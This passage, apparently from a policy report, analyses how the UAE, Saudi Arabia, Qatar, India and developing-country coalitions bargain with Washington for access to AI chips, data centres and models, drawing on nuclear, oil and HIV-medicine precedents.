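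In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). *Left off the chart*, from the newsletter Common Ground Insight, describes the investment condition as one data centre in the United States for every one in the UAE. Epoch AI estimates that Stargate UAE will cost $37.9 billion, including chips. Matching all 5 gigawatts at that price would cost about $190 billion, though partners would presumably pay for some of it.

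The announcement did not include permission to export the chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting rules. The Times of Israel's *Stargate UAE AI datacenter to begin operation in 2026* cites an estimate that a server with 72 of these chips draws about 140 kilowatts. On that basis 35,000 chips would use 68 megawatts, about a third of what the first two buildings can supply. Epoch AI thinks reported agreements let G42, Oracle or both acquire 100,000 chips a year. Filling the whole campus with GB300s at that rate would take 25 years. Newer chips, which draw more power each, could shorten that time, as could licences for other American companies, but the UAE will still need Washington's approval repeatedly.

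Very little of this was running by late 2026. UAE Preferred's promotional page *Stargate UAE on track for 2026 launch* had promised the first 200 megawatts for the third quarter. On 26 October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described them as expected. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* (2026), updated on 18 November, lists no working capacity and projects 200 megawatts for December and a full gigawatt for January 2028. Its latest satellite image was a year old, so some chips may already have been running.

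The UAE got American AI sooner through Microsoft, which has committed $15.2 billion to the country. Microsoft said in November 2025 that its Emirati data centres already had chips equivalent to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s, and that it was using them to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others.

### Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Saudi Arabia started later and is concentrating on computing power. Its sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, owns Humain, a company that aims to have 1.9 gigawatts of data centres by 2030 and 6 gigawatts by 2034. In November 2025, Humain got a licence for the same number of chips as G42. Latitude Media's *Trump called renewables a security threat* lists a $10 billion partnership with Google and a planned 500-megawatt data centre for Elon Musk's xAI, both still under construction in spring 2026.

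Marks's *The Landlord Question* compares Saudi Arabia to a landlord who owns the building and supplies the power, while tenants bring chips, models and customers. Saudi cloud companies pay about 4.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with an industrial average of about 9 cents in the United States. But American laboratories have already committed most of their training to other sites through 2027, and few have agreed to train models in Saudi Arabia. They don't know whose law would govern the weights of models trained there, or whether the Saudi government could refuse an American demand to see them.

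Chinese developers are short of chips and would be likely customers for Saudi data centres. Humain has promised not to build on Chinese technology, but that does not rule out renting American chips to Chinese customers. The American licensing rule of 19 November 2026 makes such rentals much harder, so Saudi Arabia may have to fill its data centres without Chinese developers, the customers who need them most.

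Qatar has achieved less. The think tank AGSI ranks it third in the Gulf, some way behind the other two. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund and the Canadian investor Brookfield announced a $20 billion AI infrastructure venture in December 2025, and Qatar reached its agreement with Washington on chip exports only in November 2026. Neither deal has had time to produce much.

| Deal | What the Gulf side gave | What it got | Who controls the chips and models | What Washington can still stop |
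|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and G42, from 2024 | Its Chinese suppliers; a minority stake in G42 | $1.5 billion, then local data centres and hosted models | Microsoft runs the chips; developers keep their models | New chips; use of the models |
| Stargate UAE, 2025 | Land, power, AI ties with China, investment in American data centres | A 1-gigawatt first phase, probably not yet running | G42 probably owns the chips; OpenAI uses them and keeps its models | Chips for each new phase; use of the models |
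| Humain, from 2025 | Land, cheap power, state money, a pledge on Chinese technology | A first chip licence and several American partners | Humain or its tenants own the chips; tenants keep their models | Chips beyond the first licence; use of the models |

### Shares in the companies

Gulf funds have also bought shares in AI developers. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, owns shares in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, and was one of the four founding investors in the American Stargate project. Qatar's fund has invested in Anthropic too.

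These shares give the Gulf very little say. In a memo to Anthropic's staff that Wired published in July 2025, Amodei defended taking Gulf investment but still opposed large training clusters in the region, because he did not want authoritarian governments to hold the hardware.

The shares are still sensible insurance. In Davidson's account of who gains from AI, other countries do badly if AI companies keep most of the surplus. A fund that owns part of those companies would do well in that case. The fund would lose money if competition drove down the price of AI, but then the Emirati or Saudi economy could buy AI cheaply. Few other governments have enough savings to protect themselves this way.

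### Trading data centres for model access

Leicht's proposal that allies host data centres in return for access parity would make the Gulf's idea a general strategy for middle powers. He told 80,000 Hours that a country able to offer about a gigawatt within one to two years could probably make such a deal. Developers would like to depend less on American politics and public opinion, but they cannot wait four years for a data centre to be built.

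The Carnegie model can be used to estimate roughly what a host's speed is worth to a developer. If a year's delay costs $540 million per 100 megawatts, a host that could deliver a gigawatt a year before the developer's next-best site would save it about $5.4 billion. Guaranteeing the host access in return would seem to cost the developer much less, because it would normally want to sell in that market anyway. A German site would open about 18 months after an American one, costing the developer nearly $9 billion, so Germany would have nothing to trade unless good American sites ran out.

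Even the UAE will probably miss Leicht's benchmark. Workers began clearing land for Stargate UAE in June 2025, so if the site reaches a full gigawatt in January 2028, the build will have taken about two and a half years.

The UAE also got no publicly disclosed guarantee of access parity. Leicht thinks it "couldn't ask for much", because persuading Washington to allow the chip exports was already hard. He sees the beginnings of an exchange in Stargate Norway. OpenAI has since partly withdrawn from that project, and it is now Microsoft's. Speaking while Fable 5 was offline, Leicht said that access parity was not yet part of any such deal, but that he expected it in future ones. No contract containing it has become public since.

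Larry Ellison, the chairman of Oracle, says that Stargate UAE, once completed, could connect every government agency and commercial institution in the country to the world's most advanced models. That capacity does not guarantee the UAE access to the models. If Washington treated an OpenAI model as it treated Fable 5 in June, Emirati ministries would lose the model even though the chips in Abu Dhabi would keep running.

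### War

The Gulf states had advertised themselves as safe places to build. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf neighbours that host American forces. Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September. In April Iran's armed forces released a video with a map of the Stargate UAE site, which is near an air base that houses American troops.

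The UAE has been redesigning the campus since then. The Straits Times reported that the first phase would go ahead with extra protection, but the rest would probably be spread across the country. Officials were considering underground halls, sites inside mountains, drone interceptors and electronic jamming. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

How much this matters depends on how long the danger lasts. In the Carnegie model, with a six-month delay, higher construction costs and moderate war insurance, an Emirati data centre is worth 1.7% less than an American one. With a year's delay and annual insurance at 1% of the capital cost, it is worth 7.8% less, and the UAE drops from first to sixth of the ten countries. Insurance at that rate would cost Stargate UAE nearly $380 million a year. *Momentum to invest in Gulf AI data centers* (2026), written by the consultancy DGA Group in the month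 of the strikes, predicted that American-led investment would survive. So far it has, but companies that have already started building have good reasons to finish, so the later phases will be a better test.

### Cheaper power in America, less money at home

The Gulf's advantage would also shrink if American companies solved their power problem. In the Carnegie model, the United States overtakes the UAE if the typical American project takes nine months less. Some American developers already get round the grid, for example by installing gas turbines on site. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates that one site in Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, was using about 1,037 megawatts in November, more than Stargate UAE is meant to have in 2028. Growing local opposition in the United States helps the Gulf, since another year's delay would push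 the United States down to fifth in the Carnegie model.

Lower oil income would hurt Saudi Arabia more than the UAE, because Humain's plan depends on the state at nearly every step. The Public Investment Fund pays for data centres, and the energy ministry adds power stations to supply them. At the cost per gigawatt that Epoch AI gives for Stargate UAE, 6 gigawatts would cost about $230 billion, roughly a quarter of the fund's assets. But tenants may buy many of the chips, and Humain is looking for other investors. *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), in the Saudi business newspaper الاقتصادية, reported in September that Humain hoped to raise an initial $2.5 billion.

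Selling electricity cheaply is also a continuing expense. Data centres could use up to 11.6% of Saudi power by 2030, according to a high-growth projection that Marks cites. If new supply cost two cents per kilowatt-hour more than the data centres paid, supplying them with a constant 6 gigawatts would cost the state about $1 billion a year. The state could afford that in a good year for oil, but in a bad year it would have to charge households more or charge the data centres more and lose some of its price advantage. Demand could also be large in the UAE, where the full campus could use a quarter as much power as the whole country does now, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

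### The power to switch off the electricity

A country that hosts data centres can always cut their power, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that even a single-digit share of the world's AI computing could give a country something like the influence of an oil exporter. The full Emirati campus might qualify, since it would account for a little under 5% of the more than 100 gigawatts that AI data centres may use worldwide by 2030.

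But the threat would be hard to use. A 100-megawatt data centre with recent chips earns nearly $200 million a month, so switching off a gigawatt would lose almost $2 billion of revenue a month, some of it G42's. G42 probably also owns the chips that would sit idle. OpenAI would keep its models but would have to move its customers to other data centres, which would be slow and difficult when computing power is scarce. No developer would then build in the UAE again. Most of the business the Gulf has attracted is running models, which Marks calls "migratory". He is probably right about that, though he also argues that tenants cannot leave easily because their data and weights are on the landlord's property.

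The data centres therefore protect the UAE mainly in the way Leicht hopes, by giving American companies a reason to lobby Washington.

### A purchase that includes alignment

The UAE has mostly bought access to American chips, and alignment with the United States was a condition of the sale. It gave up Chinese AI hardware because Washington would not sell to it otherwise. This was a good trade in 2025, since China could not have supplied enough advanced chips anyway, but it leaves the UAE with no second supplier when it next needs an export licence.

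Abu Dhabi has hedged a little, in the sense of paying for things it would need only if its main partner let it down. Its research institutes publish their own open-weight models, and the first version of one, K2 Think, was built by adapting a Chinese model. These models are a modest hedge, since they would not replace American chips. MGX is also backing a data-centre campus in France that may cost more than $30 billion, but the campus hardly counts as a hedge because it will use Nvidia's chips.

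Personal relationships may have helped the Gulf deals. Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026) describes Trump's approach there as aimed partly at self-enrichment. In May 2025 a Trump family company announced that MGX would use the company's digital currency for a $2 billion investment in the exchange Binance. The White House denied any conflict of interest, and no evidence has emerged that the investment secured the chips. Still, other governments might not get the same terms for the same money and electricity.

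Few countries could copy the whole bargain, which takes tens of billions of dollars, a lot of spare power and permission from Washington. Kenya's peak electricity demand is only about 2.4 gigawatts, so it would have to build new power stations before it could run a gigawatt campus. Richer countries with plenty of energy could copy the useful part, especially if American companies paid for the buildings. LCRS Politica's *Don’t Offshore American AI to the Middle East* names Australia, Canada, Finland and Norway as more reliable hosts than the Gulf. Washington would worry less about sending them chips, so they could ask for the access guarantee that the UAE did not get.

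India is the largest country that might try. It would move from fifth place to second in the Carnegie model if it could build a year faster. It can also offer American companies a domestic market of more than a billion people, which no Gulf state has.

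## How India applies strategic autonomy to advanced AI

India has been less willing than the UAE to give up other partners in return for American technology. Indian governments call their policy strategic autonomy, which means deciding each issue on India's own interests and avoiding alliances that could oblige it to follow another country. Japan, by contrast, can hedge from inside its alliance with the United States.

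### From non-alignment to a choice of partners

Jawaharlal Nehru, prime minister from 1947 to 1964, kept India out of both Cold War blocs, but he asked President Kennedy for fighter squadrons when Chinese troops broke through Indian lines in 1962. In August 1971, with war against Pakistan approaching, Indira Gandhi's government signed a 20-year treaty with the Soviet Union. The two countries promised to consult at once if anyone attacked or threatened either of them, and the Soviet Union declared that it respected India's non-alignment. It then vetoed UN ceasefire resolutions while India won the war that December. Indian doctrine has thus long allowed a close partnership with one great power, provided India can still say no to it.

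India now chooses partners issue by issue. It trains with the American, Japanese and Australian navies, buys Russian oil and missiles, and belongs to the BRICS group with Russia and China. This can be expensive, as when President Trump doubled tariffs on many Indian goods to 50% in August 2025 to penalize India for buying Russian oil.

### Thirty-four years outside the nuclear rules

Before India built a nuclear bomb, it sought protection from other powers. In 1967, three years after China's first nuclear test, Indira Gandhi sent an official, L. K. Jha, to Moscow and Washington to ask for guarantees against a Chinese nuclear attack, but he returned without one that India trusted. The following year India refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it still calls discriminatory, because the treaty let China keep its weapons and would have forbidden India to make any.

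After India's 1974 nuclear test, Canada ended its nuclear aid and the United States eventually stopped supplying fuel for two American-built reactors at Tarapur, near Mumbai. The United States also restricted other technology. In the 1980s it let India buy a Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting, but not the more powerful model India wanted. Indian engineers responded by linking many ordinary British-designed processors into their own machine, PARAM, which they finished in 1991.

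India tested five more devices in May 1998 and declared itself a nuclear-weapon state. The United States imposed sanctions but lifted most of them within about three years. In July 2005 President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to open civil nuclear trade. India would separate its civilian and military plants, put 14 of its 22 reactors under international inspection and continue its moratorium on testing. The nuclear suppliers exempted India from their rules in September 2008, and the two governments signed their agreement that October. India kept its weapons and stayed outside the NPT.

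India's refusal to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty had restricted its access to uranium, and by 2008 the shortage had left its reactors running at about half their capacity. China has also kept India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, so India can trade under the group's rules but has no vote on them.

### What Indians learned from holding out

Jaswant Singh, who soon became foreign minister, argued in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998) that decades of Indian nuclear restraint had brought no measurable benefit. Many Indian officials would draw the same lesson for AI, that other countries accommodate a state sooner when it has a capability than when it only complains. The foreign-policy scholar C. Raja Mohan, in *Impossible Allies* (2006), puts more weight on India's new partnership with Washington. Bharat Karnad, a more hawkish strategist, thought India had accepted too many limits in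 return for the US-India nuclear deal.

Pakistan's experience supports Raja Mohan's argument. Pakistan also refused to sign the NPT, and it tested nuclear bombs two weeks after India did, but Washington never offered it a similar agreement. The Bush administration wanted India as a large democratic partner as China grew stronger. Refusing to sign kept India's nuclear option open, but to get the agreement, India also needed the United States to want something from it.

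India missed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's deadline for recognition as a nuclear-weapon state, which China had met. An AI agreement that gave special rights to countries with frontier models by a certain date could exclude India in the same way. India therefore has a reason to develop models early and to be wary of any agreement that would make the present ranking of countries permanent.

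### A modest budget and rented chips

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024. It is the main national AI programme, with a budget of about $1.25 billion over five years, but the government has released the money slowly. Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) shows that the government cut planned spending for 2025–26 from 20 billion rupees to 8 billion (about $90 million), and budgeted 10 billion for the following year. By February 2026 the agency running the mission had received only 3.9% of the five-year total, according to a parliamentary reply cited by the blog veda.ng.

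The mission does better on the number of chips, the measure it emphasises most. *Democratising AI in India* (2026), from the government's Press Information Bureau, counts more than 38,000 graphics processors (GPUs), available to Indian users for 65 rupees (about 70 cents) an hour. Private cloud companies own the processors, and the state subsidises their use. veda.ng notes that the advertised price applies to weaker chips and that an Nvidia H100 costs at least twice as much. It also cites press reports that users were running only 22% of the processors that providers had committed.

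The largest known allocation went to Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reports that Sarvam got 4,096 H100 chips, with the state paying about $12 million of the $29 million bill. The government may take a stake of 1–2% in return, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. Running those chips for six months at 40% of their rated speed would provide about 2.6 × 10^25 operations, slightly more than the estimate for training GPT-4 and about a quarter of the level that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below.

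On paper, India already has enough processors for a training run close to the frontier. But they vary in quality and are spread across different companies' data centres, so developers could not easily use them as a single cluster.

### What the Indian models are for

By July 2026 the government was supporting 20 model proposals, 12 large and eight small. ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) lists Sarvam's models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, a speech model from Gnani.AI and the BharatGen family of multilingual models. The Chinese model Kimi K3 has more than 25 times as many parameters as Sarvam's larger model. Parameter counts are a rough guide to ability, but the Takshashila Institution also says that the most advanced reasoning still comes from American and Chinese models.

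Many of the newer models fill gaps that foreign companies have left. Chariot-1, which the government launched on 26 November, is designed to process Indian scripts using fewer tokens. A system designed mainly for English may need many tokens for a short Tamil sentence, which makes the model slower and more expensive to use. Chariot's developers mapped 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts onto 350 shared letters. They report that it uses up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than OpenAI's system on Indian text, with a 5–8% improvement in performance on Indian languages for the same compute, according to IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026).

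These gains would matter to a farmer asking about crop insurance in Odia, but they do not show that Chariot-1 could replace a frontier model in cyber defence or scientific research. *MeitY unveils indigenous AI Models EKA-1, Dhr 2B and 5B* (webindia123, 2026) reports that three other models the government presented earlier that month are meant partly for secure offline use. A ministry could keep using such a model during a cut-off, though only for tasks the model can already do.

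### American data centres and limits on Chinese technology

American companies are investing far more in Indian AI infrastructure than the Indian state is. Google is building a $15 billion AI hub in Visakhapatnam, and Amazon plans to spend $8.3 billion on data centres in Maharashtra. Together, these investments are more than 18 times the IndiaAI Mission's five-year budget. Microsoft announced another $17.5 billion in December 2025. The Indian government wants more of this investment, and in its 2026 budget it offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 if they serve customers abroad from Indian data centres. The Press Information Bureau says India hosts nearly a fifth of the world's data but only 3% of its data-centre capacity.

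India treats Chinese companies very differently. In April 2020 it began requiring government approval for all investment from countries that share a land border with it. After Chinese troops killed 20 Indian soldiers in the Himalayas that June, it banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps, and later many more. It also left Huawei out of its 5G trials.

Open-weight models are a partial exception. In January 2025 the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers, which would keep users' data away from China. India can therefore use Chinese models as a fallback, but it would struggle to threaten Washington with a switch to Chinese chips and data centres. Kazakhstan, though much smaller, could make that threat more convincingly.

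### Summits with everyone, technology agreements with Washington

In February 2026, India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first global AI summit in its series to be held in a developing country. The New Delhi Declaration was released on 21 February, a day after the summit ended. Its original signatories included 86 countries and two international organisations, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91.

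Getting both the United States and China to endorse the declaration from India's summit was an achievement, since Washington had refused to sign the one at the Paris summit a year earlier. But Fortune (2026) notes that the declaration is non-binding and that the week produced more investment than firm commitments. The text calls for sharing AI's benefits fairly and respecting national sovereignty, but it does not oblige anyone to supply models or chips. *Brokerage in the Black Box* describes India as a "technological swing state" that can gain influence by mediating between the two powers' approaches to AI. The summit shows that India can get both powers to endorse the same text, though this is easier when the text requires very little of them.

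India had also joined Pax Silica on 20 February, during the same summit, and in November it signed the San Francisco Declaration. It also chaired BRICS for 2026. The chair rotates among the members, so India's turn is weak evidence of its preferences, but the role required India to look for positions that China and Russia could accept while it worked with Washington on supply chains meant to exclude China.

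India's diplomatic ties are therefore more evenly balanced among the major powers than its technology ties. It holds talks with all of them, but the agreements most likely to affect its chip supply are with the United States.

### The June cut-off

Washington's order of 12 June quickly alarmed people in India, although *Tech experts pitch for Sovereign AI as US blocks access* (2026) reported no direct impact at first. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) describes India as Anthropic's second-largest market. Proposals soon included a fund of 500 billion rupees (roughly $5 billion) a year and wider use of open and Chinese models. Tejasvi Surya, who leads the ruling party's youth wing, said there was "simply no alternative" to building sovereign AI (quoted in Prokerala, *US AI curbs show need for India's sovereign AI*, 2026).

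The government was calmer in public. Its top technology official, S. Krishnan, had said on 12 June that India "won't be second to anybody", but he was launching an Indian video model, not responding to Washington (The Pioneer, *India won't be second to anybody in developing AI models*, 2026). Kumar reported in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that officials had begun work on a strategy for domestically controlled AI infrastructure.

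Krishnan raised the matter with American officials at a Pax Silica summit in Washington later that month. He told Seth the officials had assured India that access to technology, "once it is provided, will not be cut off" (*US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands*, 2026). In ANI's *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026), he said the assurance was for "trusted partners".

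This gave India a small benefit for its membership of Pax Silica. The promise was spoken, and only India has described it publicly. It does not cover models that Washington never releases to India, and Washington would presumably decide who counts as trusted. The day after Krishnan spoke, Washington began restoring Mythos 5, but only to American organisations.

There is little sign that the cut-off changed Indian policy. In July the cabinet approved a semiconductor programme worth 1.27 trillion rupees, or about $13 billion (Business Today's *Cabinet approves Semicon 2.0 with budget outlay of ₹1.27 lakh crore*, 2026), but the government had already announced it in its February budget. On 6 November Vaishnaw said India was still "very focused" on becoming the world's application capital, and that officials were finalising a roadmap for an Indian GPU (Open Magazine's *India Aims to Become Global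 AI Application Capital, Says Ashwini Vaishnaw*). Even with a roadmap, India is years away from a chip that could replace Nvidia's.

### Frontier model, applications or the American bloc

The nuclear precedent and the June order support Indians who want a frontier model, but their main problem is money. Each year, the proposed fund would spend almost five times the IndiaAI Mission's entire five-year budget, yet only about 4% of what Leicht thinks a joint middle-power laboratory would need annually. That might pay for a respectable laboratory that trails the frontier, especially with Indian salaries and freely available methods, but not for one that could keep pace with the Americans.

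The government's economists favor AI applications over frontier models. *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, from the Economic Survey published in January, argues that closing the gap at the frontier would have "prohibitive fiscal costs", made worse by export restrictions on advanced chips. It recommends smaller systems for particular industries, built on open technology. The survey also warns against simply buying foreign products, saying that "passive consumption is the riskiest position of all", as quoted in Outlook Business' *Late Entry An Edge, India Can Chase Inclusive, Resource-Efficient AI Path*. Kapoor and Saad object that India's late start now limits what its developers can do at home, and note that Indians are already the largest group of ChatGPT's mobile users, at 13.5%.

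Focusing on AI applications works well if the newest models are only slightly better than cheaper ones. A crop-disease service, for example, can switch models when one supplier becomes unreliable. Indian software companies are more exposed because they sell skilled work to foreign clients who could buy better AI instead. If the newest models gave American or Irish competitors a large advantage, having a cheaper model to fall back on would not save those contracts.

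Supporters of joining the American bloc can answer that India already depends on American technology, so it should get firm terms in exchange. Their reading of the 2008 nuclear agreement is also the stronger one. But India would have to give up some freedom in dealing with Russia and China, and the June order applied even to treaty allies such as Britain. Signing Pax Silica while keeping other partnerships is a reasonable compromise, at least until Washington insists on exclusivity.

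### Whether autonomy survives dependence

| Layer | What India has | What Washington could stop |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | Many developers, and public services such as the translation platform Bhashini | Those that rely on American models |
| Models | Indian models for languages, speech and offline use; foreign open weights | Hosted American models, at once |
| Chips | More than 38,000 GPUs in Indian companies' data centres | New chips and replacements |
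| Large data centres | Sites that Google, Amazon and Microsoft own | New chips, and American models running there |

India could keep many public services running through a short cut-off, but a long one would be much harder to manage because nearly all its AI chips are American designs. An Indian minister told parliament in March that GPUs are "primarily manufactured in one country", according to News On AIR's *Total of 190 projects have been approved under India AI Mission* (2026). That country is Taiwan, but the US government controls where most of the chips may go. The PARAM engineers could buy their processors from a British company, but their successors have no comparable source. PARAM Siddhi-AI, a supercomputer that Indian researchers share today, runs on Nvidia chips.

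India's nuclear strategy is hard to repeat with AI. Its plutonium stayed usable through decades of sanctions, but its AI chips would soon be out of date. India waited 34 years after its first nuclear test for the suppliers to relent, and even three years could be too long in AI.

For now India can act independently in diplomacy but only partly in technology. It can refuse an American request without losing everything it gets from the United States, because American companies want its customers and engineers, and the US government wants its help against China. If the American lead grew, the customers and engineers would probably remain valuable for some time, but India's help against China might not, since a United States that had clearly beaten China would have less need of a counterweight. India could try to make up for this by also speaking for other developing countries, if they were willing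 to bargain together.

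## Whether developing countries can act together

The Group of 77, the main bloc of developing countries at the United Nations, has 134 members, more than two-thirds of the UN's total. They include India, the UAE, Kenya and Haiti. Most members individually have little that an AI leader needs, so they have the most to gain from bargaining as a group.

### What a united group could obtain

Better terms of sale are probably the easiest gain from acting together. At a summit in Barbados on 23 November 2026, Prime Minister Mia Mottley said a government should be able to cut off a foreign model in an emergency and that this had to be "a condition of the sale", according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a company that disliked the condition could stop selling there. It would be much less willing to give up fifty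 countries that all required the same clause.

A group could also share computing power. Suppose ten countries each need 200 chips on an ordinary day and 1,000 on a busy one. Separately, they would have to buy 10,000 in total. If no more than three are ever busy at once, a shared pool of 4,400 would be enough. The summit's participants proposed regional pools of this kind, paid for by governments, businesses and philanthropies (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The other members would have to trust the host country, which could cut them off. The chips would also still need American export licences.

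Developing countries could also refuse to endorse the leader's rules. A leader that wanted its safety tests to become the world standard would need many governments to adopt them. But refusing would have little effect on a leader that doesn't want international rules.

### A UN panel that Washington voted against

In 2024 the United States and China both sought developing countries' support. In March the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI, which had more than 120 co-sponsors (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). In July it adopted a Chinese resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, but neither resolution required anyone to provide funding.

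In August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025) without a vote, creating a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. By the following February, the United States openly opposed both, calling them a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. It demanded a recorded vote on the panel's 40 members, which the Assembly approved by 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States (United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*). Later that month, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that Washington "totally" rejected global governance of AI (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026)). He urged countries to build sovereign AI on American technology instead (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026)).

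The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. All 193 UN members could take part, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts delegations from 163 countries. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that 111 of the countries had never joined any discussion on AI. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first in the consultations beforehand, while most other groups put safety first. The United States sent a White House adviser to speak about adoption and economic growth. The Dialogue will meet again in New York in May 2027, but it has no mandate beyond that.

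Before the Dialogue, the Group of 77 (2026) asked for travel money and for no overlapping sessions, because many of its delegations are too small to attend two meetings at once. It also wanted the agenda to cover finance, the environmental effects of mining minerals for AI, and unilateral coercive measures, a UN term for sanctions imposed by individual states. In Geneva it asked for permanent support for universities, regulators and research centres, as well as technology transfer and fair access to data and digital infrastructure. But it asked only for "voluntary" financing to pay for all this, which rich countries could decline to provide without breaking any promise.

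The vote on the panel shows that developing countries can create an institution over American objections, at least when Europe supports them, but they can't obtain chips by voting.

### What has arrived

In *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a Global Fund for AI, starting with $1–3 billion. Over two to four years, the fund would help a first group of countries get a minimum of computing power, data, skills and models. In New Delhi in February 2026, he asked for $3 billion (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). The fund was still a proposal at the Barbados summit nine months later.

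Five American technology companies may together spend more than $3 billion on infrastructure in a day and a half. At the prices in Leicht's plan for a joint laboratory, $3 billion would buy about 30,000 advanced chips and the data centres to house them. Japan's Noetra plans to use roughly the same number of chips. If the money were split equally among the 92 countries the UN counts as vulnerable because they are very poor, landlocked or small islands, each would get about $33 million.

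The UN report suggests technology companies could donate 0.01–0.05% of the value of certain transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $3 billion would require $6 trillion of transactions. The report's model is a charge on airline tickets that has raised over $2.5 billion for global health since 2006, but France and other governments made that charge compulsory.

The African Union's ministers endorsed a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. It calls for national strategies, training, data centres and data collection in African languages, but it came with no dedicated fund. In April 2025 a summit in Kigali resolved to create a $60 billion African AI fund. Three months later, the UN report warned that several recent announcements of this kind had no clear source of money. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme are further along with a smaller scheme, which was moving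 into implementation in October 2026 (Whitehead (2026), in *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*).

BRICS includes Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and newer members such as the UAE and Ethiopia. At their 2025 summit in Rio de Janeiro, BRICS leaders called for AI governance that would respect sovereignty, operate under national rules and the UN Charter, and meet the needs of the Global South. In 2026 BRICS ministers reaffirmed that statement and called for cooperation to make AI resources more accessible, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*. Their text added little to the Rio statement. Science academies from ten countries discussed shared computing infrastructure in June 2026 (*INSA convenes BRICS Science Academies Forum on AI for sustainable development* (2026)). But a shared BRICS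 data centre would need a supplier that both India and China accepted, which would be hard to find because India limits Chinese technology.

| Commitment | Amount | Delivered by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel and Global Dialogue | No money for countries' own AI | Panel at work; first Dialogue held |
| UN Global Fund for AI | $3 billion sought | Nothing; still a proposal |
| African AI fund, Kigali summit | $60 billion | No known payments |
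| African Development Bank and UNDP scheme | At least $1 billion sought | Starting in five countries |
| Regional chip pools, Barbados summit | None stated | Nothing; proposed in November |
| BRICS statement on AI governance | None | A second text supporting the first |

### The New International Economic Order

In the 1970s, developing countries used their majority in the UN General Assembly to demand new economic rules. In late 1973, Arab producers cut oil exports during a war with Israel, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. Many governments concluded that exporters of other raw materials could also put pressure on rich countries. On 1 May 1974, the General Assembly adopted a declaration calling for a New International Economic Order. Its supporters wanted higher and steadier commodity prices, control over foreign companies, cheaper technology and more say in the International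 Monetary Fund (IMF). That December, the Assembly passed a charter of states' economic rights by 120 votes to 6. The six included the United States, Britain and West Germany, whose money and markets the plan depended on.

Rich countries negotiated for years and conceded little. UN officials had proposed a $6 billion fund to stabilise commodity prices. Governments agreed on about $750 million in 1980, and the agreement took effect only in 1989.

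The coalition's strength came from oil, which few of its members exported. Importers such as Kenya and Brazil had to pay the higher oil price. The oil exporters gave some aid and for a time insisted that talks on energy also cover development, but they never cut off supplies to secure the rest of the coalition's programme. Copper and bauxite producers tried to imitate them without lasting success. After Mexico announced in August 1982 that it could not pay its debts, many of the coalition's governments had to ask the IMF and Western banks for help.

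The African and UN proposals on AI could fail in a similar way, because most of what they ask for has to come from the countries and companies that are ahead.

### How HIV medicines became affordable

In 2000, a year's supply of the drug combinations that kept people with HIV alive cost $10,000 or more in rich countries. Most of the people who needed them lived in Africa. In 1997, South Africa had passed a law making it easier to import cheaper medicines, and drug companies sued to stop it. The United States put trade pressure on South Africa, and later brought a complaint against Brazil at the World Trade Organization (WTO).

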